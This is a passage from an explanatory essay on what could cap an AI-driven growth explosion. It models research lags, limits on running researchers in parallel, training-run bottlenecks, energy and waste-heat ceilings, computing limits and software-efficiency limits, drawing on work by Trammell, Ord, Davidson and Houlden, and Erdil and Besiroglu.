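where x(n) is the quantity after n rounds. If x(n) is finite, then so is its square, and so is x(n+1). A quantity that starts out finite is therefore finite after any number of rounds. The same is true of any other rule that adds a finite amount each time, however steeply that amount rises with x.

### Growth with a lag

Time can also be continuous, with a lag between an improvement and its effect. In the equation

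dx/dt = a·x(t − D)²

today's growth depends on the value of x a time D ago. The lag might be the time it takes to put a new idea to use.

Mathematicians solve this equation one interval at a time. Suppose that D is one year, a is 0.25 and x was 1 throughout the year before the start. During the first year, the right-hand side depends only on that earlier value, so x rises from 1 to 1.25. During the second year, it depends on the first year's path, x = 1 + 0.25t, which is now known. Adding up 0.25·(1 + 0.25t)² over a year gives 0.32, so x ends the second year at 1.57. The third year's growth follows from the second year's path, and so on. Each interval adds a finite amount, so x is always finite.

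Li and colleagues prove the same result for a more general equation, in which the AI systems doing research are one lag out of date but the difficulty of finding new ideas depends on the latest technology. Any fixed lag rules out a blow-up, whatever the returns to research, even when ideas arrive at random times.

The table compares the two equations with growth that has no delay. In every column, x starts at 1, a is 0.25, and each step or lag lasts a year.

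| Years | No delay | Steps | Lag | Constant 25% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 4 | infinite | 3.7 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| 6 | – | 19 | 7.5 | 3.8 |
| 8 | – | 3,200 | 47 | 6.0 |
| 10 | – | 1.6 trillion | about 4,500 | 9.3 |

Even when x stays finite, it grows enormously. In the tenth year, x increases 640,000-fold in the steps column and 17-fold in the lag column. In the eleventh year, it increases more than 150-fold in the lag column.

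Li and colleagues also add a three-month lag to Chan and colleagues' illustration of automated AI research, in which software quality otherwise reaches infinity after 19 months. With the lag, software quality stays finite, but its logarithm eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. At that pace, a system that has improved a thousandfold will have improved a millionfold about six months later, and a trillionfold about six months after that.

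Even the blow-up date remains useful when the rounds are short. If each step in the table took about four days instead of a year, x would grow a millionfold within about two months of the original date. A delay starts to matter once x would otherwise grow substantially within a single round, which happens almost immediately when rounds last a year.

These results assume that all the feedback is delayed. If the model in the lag column also had an immediate feedback one hundredth as strong as the delayed one, adding 0.0025·x² a year, x would be at least 4,500 by the tenth year. The immediate feedback alone would then take x to infinity within about a month.

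### Rounds that get shorter

A blow-up remains possible if the rounds get shorter. Ord proves that growth in steps reaches infinity in finite time if and only if the times of all the rounds add up to a finite total and the increases in x add up to infinity.

If the nth round takes 1/n years, the total time is infinite, so x does not blow up, even if each round multiplies it by 2^x. If the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years, all the rounds together take about 101 years, and x blows up even if the nth round adds only 1/n to it. Whether x blows up therefore depends more on how quickly the rounds shorten than on how much each one improves x.

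The length of a round is different from the doubling time. In the steps column above, x doubles 19 times in the tenth year, or about once every 19 days, but all those doublings belong to one round, which still takes a year.

Ord uses a simplified version of Solomonoff's model to illustrate rounds that keep getting shorter. Each doubling of computing speed makes AI researchers twice as fast, which halves the time to the next doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, speed becomes infinite after four years. If no doubling could take less than a month, speed would be only 64 times its original value after four years. In the fifth year, however, it would double 12 more times, a further 4,096-fold increase.

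Ord thinks AI progress could plausibly follow a similar path, accelerating while automation shortens the rounds, then becoming a very fast exponential once the rounds can get no shorter, and finally levelling off near a ceiling. He also thinks progress could be dangerous without continuing to accelerate, since a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year.

### How many researchers can work at once

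A minimum time per round is a fixed limit, but technology can raise the limit on how many researchers can usefully work at the same time. Trammell (2026) studies this second limit in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*.

A company can double its output by building an identical second factory, but if it hires a second research team identical to the first, that team might only repeat the same discoveries. Extra researchers help only if someone can divide the work into different tasks, have people or machines do them at the same time, and combine the results.

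Standard growth models allow for some duplication. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), for example, assumes that doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 68% faster. But adding enough researchers can still make progress arbitrarily fast. On this assumption, about two million times as many researchers would make a year's progress in ten minutes.

Trammell finds this implausible. If the owner of a robot factory wanted to double its productivity, today's engineers with today's tools couldn't do it in ten minutes, however many joined the project. They would have to find possible improvements, make the changes and test them, probably several times over.

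Automated research might grow more suddenly than human research ever has. Leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers, but Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough computing power to do the work of 2 million to 200 million, once AI systems match human experts at today's running costs.

Trammell's model keeps the usual assumption that ideas get harder to find, but adds a new variable, parallelization technology. This means the tools and methods for dividing, coordinating and combining research. Effective research is the lesser of two quantities:

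- raw research inputs, such as the number of AI researchers
- the amount of research that the parallelization technology can handle at once

If the available tools can coordinate at most 1,000 researchers, hiring another thousand adds nothing until the tools improve. Such tools include an accurate simulator of the robot factory, which would let engineers test many changes at once, and Anthropic's system for coordinating teams of AI agents.

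What happens after AI takes over all the research depends on how quickly this technology improves.

| Parallelization technology improves | Result |
|---|---|
| at least as quickly as effective research inputs | the usual explosion |
| faster than the technological frontier, but more slowly than research inputs | a slower explosion |
| only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth | growth may be faster than before, but does not accelerate indefinitely |

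Chan and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of the effect, though the calculation is not Trammell's. Chan and colleagues assume that the number of effective researchers doubles whenever software quality does. Suppose instead that coordination limits the number of effective researchers from the start. If each doubling of software quality raises that limit by 80%, ε falls from 0.39 to about 0.18 and the blow-up comes after 39 months instead of 19. If each doubling raises it by 65%, growth is exponential, and with anything less, the growth rate falls over time.

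The first two cases still end in a blow-up because the limit can rise indefinitely in the model. A fixed minimum time per round would prevent it in those cases too.

Trammell's model and the standard model both rule out an explosion on fixed inputs if software has improved more slowly than research inputs have grown. If software has improved faster, the standard model predicts an explosion, but Trammell's allows either outcome. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held back progress more than a shortage of ways to coordinate them, so history provides little evidence about the coordination limit.

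### Ways around the limit

AI researchers could not feasibly acquire enough chips to run every possible experiment at once and keep the best result. Trammell illustrates this with a model that has 10 trillion parameters. Even if each parameter could take only two values, there would be 2^(10 trillion) versions to try. Just storing them with today's technology would require a structure so large that light could not cross it in the age of the universe.

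In practice, two things make AI research hard to do in parallel. First, some calculations in an experiment have to wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments but don't make each one finish sooner, though faster chips would. Second, researchers have to avoid repeating one another's work, learn from one another's results and decide which directions deserve more effort.

AI systems may be much better than people at this second part. New copies of a model can start with the same knowledge, without years of education, and can share code and experimental records. Trammell therefore expects that replacing people with AI could bring a large one-time jump in the number of researchers who can work together. The new limit might still constrain progress if the number of AI researchers kept growing fast enough.

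AI could also speed up research without adding researchers. Trammell gives three ways:

- Each system could become more intelligent, and in particular better at choosing which experiments to run, a skill known as research taste.
- AI systems presumably wouldn't leave a company to start a competitor. In some growth models, this would speed up technological progress greatly.
- Developers could make AI systems think more differently from one another than people do. Today's copies tend to share the same biases, and Trammell suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

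*TasteVal* (2026) compares the research taste of AI systems with that of human experts. It estimates that when an AI system gains 4.6 points on an index of AI capabilities, the improvement in its taste helps research as much as doubling the computing power available for experiments. If AI directed every experiment, each point would add about 0.151 to the logarithm of effective computing power, which is close to the critical value of 0.154 in one model of AI research. But the test uses small experiments on a single chip with quick and reliable scoring, and the paper assumes that taste improves at the same rate in the much larger experiments at leading companies.

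Nobody has measured how quickly parallelization technology improves. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and measuring each group's progress over a fixed period. Beyond some number, extra agents would mostly duplicate work or interfere with one another. Researchers could measure how far better coordination tools raised that number. Using the same problem and period for every group would help separate the effect of crowding from the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

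### Training runs

Training is probably the longest step in AI research that has to happen in sequence. Chan and colleagues note that training a leading model can take three months or more. Only six three-month runs, one after another, would fit into the 19 months before the blow-up in their illustration.

A long step also limits how much the whole process gains from speeding up the other steps. *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (Duraisamy, 2025) applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, to scientific research. If AI does a fraction f of the work infinitely fast, the whole process becomes at most 1/(1 − f) times as fast. Suppose a company takes a year to develop a model, including three months of training. If everything except the training took no time, it could develop models at most four times as fast. A shortage of computing power could impose a similar limit. Forethought's *Will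 Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* calculates that, under one assumption about how much research depends on computing power, even unlimited AI researchers would make software progress only about 30 times as fast.

Developers can avoid some of the wait by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch, or by using more efficient methods that reach the same ability with less training. Chan and colleagues think it is unclear how far either approach can go. Ord thinks that redesigning the software around a model can take only seconds, but that the gains would probably run out quickly if the model stayed the same.

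Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report how long their rounds of training take, because a blow-up depends partly on how much shorter those rounds can become.

### Factories, power plants and machines that build machines

Physical feedback is usually slower. Chan and colleagues estimate that each cycle of improving computing hardware takes years, and Ord allows decades for replacing the light-based process that prints the most advanced chips. The chipmaker TSMC began building its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and started large-scale production there in late 2024. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle nuclear plant in Georgia each took about ten years to build. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* predicts that software progress will be especially fast, partly because it doesn't have to wait for manufacturing.

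These times are longer than the physical minimum. Permits, financing and mistakes account for part of them, and robots could work around the clock. Bacteria can copy themselves in about 20 minutes, so reproduction doesn't inherently take years, although a bacterium is far simpler to make than a chip factory.

A construction lag matters more as machines become more productive. Suppose each machine can build m new machines a year, and that people use all machines to build more of them. If nothing wears out and there is no lag, the number of machines grows at a rate of m. If each new machine takes a time D to start working, today's additions come from work that a smaller stock of machines began a time D ago. The growth rate, g, is then the solution of

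g = m·e^(−g·D)

The next table shows how long the number of machines takes to double.

| Machines built per machine per year (m) | No lag | Lag of one year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 months | 9.8 months |
| 20 | 13 days | 3.8 months |
| 200 | 1.3 days | 2.1 months |

The stock can double in less time than the lag because each machine starts work on many others before the first one is ready. But making machines a hundred times as productive shortens the doubling time by a factor of less than five if the lag stays at one year. Shortening the lag helps more. At m = 20, cutting it from a year to a month reduces the doubling time from 3.8 months to 27 days, while making the machines ten times as productive reduces the doubling time only to 2.1 months.

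## Limits on size: energy, matter and the efficiency of software

Delays limit only how quickly a quantity can grow. Energy, matter and the laws of physics limit how large it can become, and a growth model that includes such a limit never reaches infinity.

### Growth toward a ceiling

The simplest way to add a ceiling, K, to the growth equation is to multiply growth by the share of the ceiling that is still unused:

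dx/dt = a·x^(1+ε)·(1 − x/K)

When x is far below K, the new factor is close to 1 and hardly matters. When x reaches K, growth stops.

The growth rate is now a·x^ε·(1 − x/K). As x rises, the feedback raises this rate and the ceiling lowers it. The derivative of the growth rate with respect to x is

a·ε·x^(ε−1) − (a/K)·(1+ε)·x^ε

This is positive while x is small and reaches zero at

x = K·ε/(1+ε)

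Beyond that point, growth slows. If ε = 1, growth peaks at half the ceiling, with one doubling left. If ε = 0.1, it peaks at an eleventh of the ceiling, with about three and a half doublings left.

With ε = 1, the growth rate peaks at a·K/4, which is K/(4·x0) times a·x0, the initial rate without a ceiling. For other values of ε, this multiple is (K/x0)^ε·(ε/(1+ε))^ε/(1+ε).

The table gives the highest yearly growth rate for a quantity that would start out growing at 3% without a ceiling.

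| Ceiling, as a multiple of the present level | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.7% (at the start) | 3.7% | 7.5% |
| 1,000 | 4.3% | 37% | 750% |
| 1 million | 8.5% | 1,155% | 750,000% |

A ceiling ten times the present level removes nearly all of the acceleration. Even with ε = 1, annual growth rises only from 2.7% to 7.5% over 34 years, then falls back to 2.7% within another ten. With a ceiling of 1,000, growth peaks after 33.5 years, when x is doubling every 34 days. With a ceiling of a million, it peaks within a few hours of the original blow-up date, when x is doubling every 49 minutes.

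In a model with the factor (1 − x/K), the ceiling K has almost no effect on growth until x gets close to it. At 1% of the ceiling, the factor lowers the growth rate by only 1%. Some real limits slow growth much earlier, as falling birth rates did for world population and weak links can for an economy.

### Energy on Earth

For physical quantities, K is at least roughly known. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) puts the sunlight that reaches Earth at 5.47 million exajoules a year, while people use 633 exajoules. Energy use could therefore grow about 8,600-fold, or double 13 times, before it matched all that sunlight.

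Heat sets a tighter limit on energy that doesn't come from the sun. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) explains that nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Fossil fuels, nuclear fission and fusion add heat that Earth would not otherwise receive, and the planet must warm to radiate it into space. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that the surface would reach the boiling point of water after energy use had grown about 22,000-fold, or doubled a little over 14 times.

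Earth would become uninhabitable well before that. Abbot and Malani (2025), in *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth*, consider a runaway greenhouse, in which warming puts more water vapor into the air and the vapor traps still more heat. Climate models' estimates of the extra sunlight needed to cause this range from 10% to more than 21%. People would release as much extra heat if their energy use, all of it from fuels, doubled only nine or ten times, to roughly 600 to 1,300 times today's level.

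Solar power mostly avoids this problem, because sunlight warms the planet whether or not people use it. But Earth reflects about 30% of the sunlight that reaches it. Collectors that captured all of it would raise the amount absorbed by 43%, well above both estimates for a runaway greenhouse. An economy confined to Earth's surface therefore could not use all 13 doublings.

Large stocks of fuel do little to prolong exponential growth. The oceans contain enough deuterium, a form of hydrogen that fusion reactors could burn, to sustain today's energy use for about 25 billion years. If energy use grew by 3% a year, the deuterium would run out after about 680 years, and waste heat would become intolerable after little more than 200 years.

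Nachtrieb and Smith warn that AI could raise the growth of electricity demand from 3% to 15% a year. At 15%, energy use would reach their boiling limit in 67 years instead of 333. The 15% figure comes from the recent growth of data centers, which use only about 1.5% of the world's electricity, so the warning depends on a small sector keeping its growth rate after it has become most of the economy.

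Collectors in space could raise the limit. The sun's total output is about 19 trillion times present energy use, enough for about 44 doublings. Further growth would require reaching other stars, and the speed of light would limit how fast people could spread. If energy use grew in proportion to the volume of space they occupied, 3% annual growth would require the frontier to move faster than light once it was 100 light-years away.

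### Engines and computers

Better technology can get more out of the same energy, but physics limits some of these gains too. A power plant that runs on heat can convert at most a fraction 1 − Tc/Th of that heat into electricity, where Th is the temperature of the heat source and Tc is the temperature of the surroundings, both measured from absolute zero. This maximum, called the Carnot limit, is 66% for steam at 600 °C and surroundings at 25 °C. A plant that already converts 40% could therefore improve by a factor of only 1.6, less than one doubling.

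Solar cells have somewhat more room to improve. *Macroeconomic dynamics in a finite world based on thermodynamic potential* puts their current efficiency at about 20% and the limit for any possible device at about 70%, which leaves 1.8 doublings. It also estimates that people waste about two-thirds of the energy they use. Eliminating that waste would only triple the useful amount.

Computers are much further from their limit. By Landauer's principle, a computer must release at least k·T·ln 2 of heat when it erases one bit of information, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature, this is about 3×10^−21 joules. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) assumes that a basic arithmetic operation erases about ten bits. At that limit, one joule could power 3×10^19 operations, compared with about 10^13 today. This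 is a 3-million-fold improvement, or between 21 and 22 doublings.

Present chip technology may allow only about a 200-fold improvement in energy efficiency, or seven to eight doublings. One obstacle is that chips spend much of their energy moving data. According to *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023), an arithmetic operation takes about 0.15 picojoules, while sending a single bit off the chip takes 1 to 10. Landauer's limit on energy use, however, applies only to operations that destroy information, so reversible computers, which would preserve it, could in principle use less energy than the limit.

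| Limit | Multiple of the present level | Doublings left | What it limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carnot limit, for the plant above | 1.6 | 0.7 | electricity from a unit of heat |
| Best possible solar cell | 3.5 | 1.8 | electricity from a unit of sunlight |
| Runaway greenhouse | 600–1,300 | 9–10 | energy from fuels on Earth |
| Sunlight reaching Earth | 8,600 | 13 | solar energy on Earth |
| Landauer limit | 3 million | 21–22 | ordinary computation per joule |
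| The sun's whole output | 19 trillion | 44 | energy in the solar system |

The limits in the table all apply to physical quantities. They don't determine how much the results are worth to people, so they don't directly limit economic output.

### Growth in value with a fixed supply of energy

Economists measure output as the quantity of each good or service multiplied by its price. To illustrate how output can grow without more resources, Abbot and Malani imagine a country that produces only housing and entertainment, both from land. Taller buildings provide more housing on the same land, and television lets millions watch a play performed on a single stage. People can also shift their spending from things that need a lot of land to things that need little.

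Energy has followed this pattern to some extent. From 1965 to 2020, world population grew by 1.54% a year and income per person by 1.73%, but energy use grew by only 2.07%, because output per unit of energy rose by 1.2% a year. If that improvement continued and population stayed constant, income per person could grow by 1.2% a year with no increase in energy use.

Physicists have often doubted that economic growth could last. *Entropy and the Limits to Growth* (Kümmel, 2024) stresses that nothing happens without energy conversion. *Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth* (Hein and Rudelle, 2020) extends the historical relationship between output and energy, and finds that 2% growth would warm the planet by 7 °C within a few centuries at best. After that, the economy could grow only in space. This result assumes that the relationship will continue, which economists dispute.

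Tom Murphy, the physicist who writes the blog Do the Math, is the best-known skeptic. In his post *Can Economic Growth Last?* (2011), he starts from the growth of American energy use, about 2.9% a year since 1650, and asks what an end to such growth would mean for the economy. He has also calculated that continued growth in energy use would boil the oceans' surface in a little over 400 years. UC San Diego Today reports that he means this as proof that the past growth of energy use can't continue indefinitely, not as a prediction. Many economists accept that but reply that the value of output can keep rising anyway.

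The best argument for the physicists' side concerns essential goods. Cooking a meal, heating a house or moving a ton of steel takes a minimum amount of energy. Once technology is close to those minimums and energy use is constant, people can't have more of these things. If other goods are poor substitutes for them, total output has a ceiling too. Energy accounts for about 4% of output, by one estimate that Abbot and Malani cite. By the weak-link formula, if everything except energy became infinitely abundant, output would rise 25-fold at an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, but only fourfold at 0.3.

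The economists' best argument is that higher quality is not known to require more energy. A pill that cures a disease can take as little energy to make as one that does nothing. So far, people have got more value from a unit of energy year after year, but the weak-link calculation assumes no such improvement. Part of the past improvement came from better engines and lamps, whose efficiency has physical limits, but part came from better designs and new kinds of goods, for which nobody has calculated a limit.

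The disagreement is therefore about how far value per unit of energy can rise. At 1.2% a year, it would increase 36-fold in 300 years, which is fairly easy to imagine. In a thousand years it would increase about 150,000-fold, so an hour of electricity would have to provide more value than 17 years of it does now.

Abbot and Malani also show that the dates depend heavily on how quickly research gets harder. They assume that output keeps growing at its historical rate and calculate how much energy this would take. If 1% better technology makes further progress 0.9% harder, waste heat never becomes a problem. If it makes progress 1.1% harder, waste heat becomes a problem in under 200 years, and at 2.5% in under 100. The results differ so much because energy contributes only about 2% of output in their model. To make up for a 1% shortfall in technology, the economy would need about 65% more energy.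 A real economy would probably grow more slowly instead.

Neither side's argument supports infinite output by a fixed date. With a fixed supply of energy, a blow-up would require infinite value per joule. A finite region with finite energy can hold only a finite amount of information, so people could make only finitely many different things in it. If each has a finite value, one of them is the best possible. Physics gives no estimate of how much better that would be than what people have today.

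### The limits of software

Software can also improve without using more energy, but no equivalent of Landauer's formula gives the limit on that improvement. A fixed set of chips can run only finitely many different programs, so a best one must exist. Forecasters who want to include this limit have to guess how good the best program is.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) model what happens after AI systems take over research on AI software. The outcome depends on how much this speeds up progress at first, how quickly further improvements get harder to find, and how far software is from its limits.

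They estimate the limit on software efficiency in two steps, first how far AI training is from the efficiency of human learning and then how much further it could improve. A note from Forethought gives a rough version of the calculation. A human brain performs about 10^24 operations in a lifetime of learning, and the note assumes that training GPT-6, then a future model, would take 10^29. If each operation is equally useful, AI training could become 10^5 times as efficient before it matched human learning.

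Davidson and Houlden add another four to ten orders of magnitude because human learning is far from perfect. People spend little of their time on focused study and learn from a small amount of data for the size of their brains. Davidson asked people with relevant expertise to guess how much each improvement could help. They guessed, for example, that better data could make learning 3 to 300 times as efficient, and better learning algorithms 3 to 30 times. The lowest guesses for all the improvements multiply to about four orders of magnitude and the highest to twelve, which Davidson and Houlden reduced to ten in case they had counted some gains twice.

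The total distance to the limit is 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12, or about 40 doublings. Davidson and Houlden equate one order of magnitude with about a year of progress at the recent pace, so this distance also limits how many years of progress an explosion could compress. They think there is about a 60% chance that an explosion would compress more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. If the limit were only 9 orders of magnitude away, ten years of progress would be impossible.

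A limit can also end the acceleration long before software reaches that limit. Davidson thinks that even if the returns to research started above one, the threshold for acceleration, there is a good chance they would fall below it within ten orders of magnitude.

To illustrate the effect with a simple calculation, suppose that doubling research effort at first gives 1.5 doublings of efficiency, and that this number falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limit. Suppose also that research effort rises in proportion to efficiency, and that progress starts at two orders of magnitude a year, twice the recent pace.

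| Distance to the limit (orders of magnitude) | Progress when acceleration ends | Peak pace, compared with the start | Progress in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3 | 3.7 times | 4.7 |
| 12 | 4 | 5.7 times | 6.1 |
| 15 | 5 | 8.8 times | 7.7 |

If the limit is at a distance of 12, the pace drops below its starting level after about 15 months, and growth in the second year is only 1.6 orders of magnitude. A more distant limit makes the explosion larger and faster.

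How the returns decline matters even more than the distance to the ceiling. If they stayed at 1.5 until software was near its ceiling, as in the equation with the factor (1 − x/K), progress would peak at about 4,700 times its starting pace instead of 5.7 times. The evidence about returns comes from software far below any ceiling, so it can't show which pattern of decline is closer to the truth.

The distance to the limits is little more than a guess. A critic on the forum LessWrong asked why better data should improve learning by at most 300 times rather than 3,000 or 3 million, since known physical limits hardly constrain the answer. Davidson agreed that the range should be much wider, which would make very dramatic explosions more likely. But he thought the estimates still provided some information, because ten orders of magnitude, for example, is a lot compared with past efficiency gains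 in machine learning and more than many other technologies have achieved. He took this as a reason to think that returns could well fall too low to sustain acceleration along the way.

### Physical limits and 30% growth

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) ask whether AI that can replace human workers might make world output grow by 30% or more in a year. They consider it "very unlikely" (a 1% to 10% probability on their scale) that fundamental physical limits would prevent this.

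Their main reason is that the economy is so far from those limits. They think Earth could support 10^40 computer operations a year, enough to run the equivalent of 10^17 human workers, or more than ten million times the present population. Their estimates for energy are less consistent. They write in one passage that sunlight allows about a thousandfold increase, and in another that it allows about a ten-thousandfold increase, which is close to Nachtrieb and Smith's figure.

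Erdil and Besiroglu are less confident about practical shortages of land, energy or capital. They estimate that growth has sped up about 30-fold since farming began and has met one major bottleneck, when population growth stopped responding to output. From this, they use a simple statistical rule to estimate a 40% chance of another bottleneck before growth becomes ten times faster. One past bottleneck is very little evidence, and after looking at specific resources they lower the probability to between 10% and 33%.

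The equation with a ceiling gives a rough check on these judgments. For growth to rise from 3% to 30%, the ceiling must be at least 40 times the present level if ε = 1, and about 400 times if ε = 0.55, Roodman's estimate from the history of world output. The sunlight limit is far above both. If output stayed proportional to energy use and all the energy came from fuels, the runaway greenhouse limit would still let growth peak at roughly 37% to 56% with ε = 0.55.

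Land use has not followed output in the past. In Abbot and Malani's data, land in use grew by only 0.07% a year from 1960 to 2016, while output per unit of land rose by 3.85%. Land would be a more restrictive limit if output had to grow in proportion to built-up land. Towns and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometers of habitable land, so they could expand only 67-fold, and growth would peak at about 11% with ε = 0.55.

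These ceilings limit how long fast growth could last. At 30% a year, output increases a hundredfold in less than 18 years and 8,600-fold in about 35. Erdil and Besiroglu's definition of explosive growth requires only one year at that rate, so physical limits could end an explosion within a few decades without preventing it from starting.

People who doubt that growth will reach 30% usually have other reasons. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), a reply to Erdil and Besiroglu, predicts that AI will speed up growth considerably, but in a series of temporary surges. It argues that research has diminishing returns even with unlimited AI researchers. It also argues that companies will not keep expanding production unless people buy what they make, and that people have only 24 hours a day in which to consume, however rich they become.
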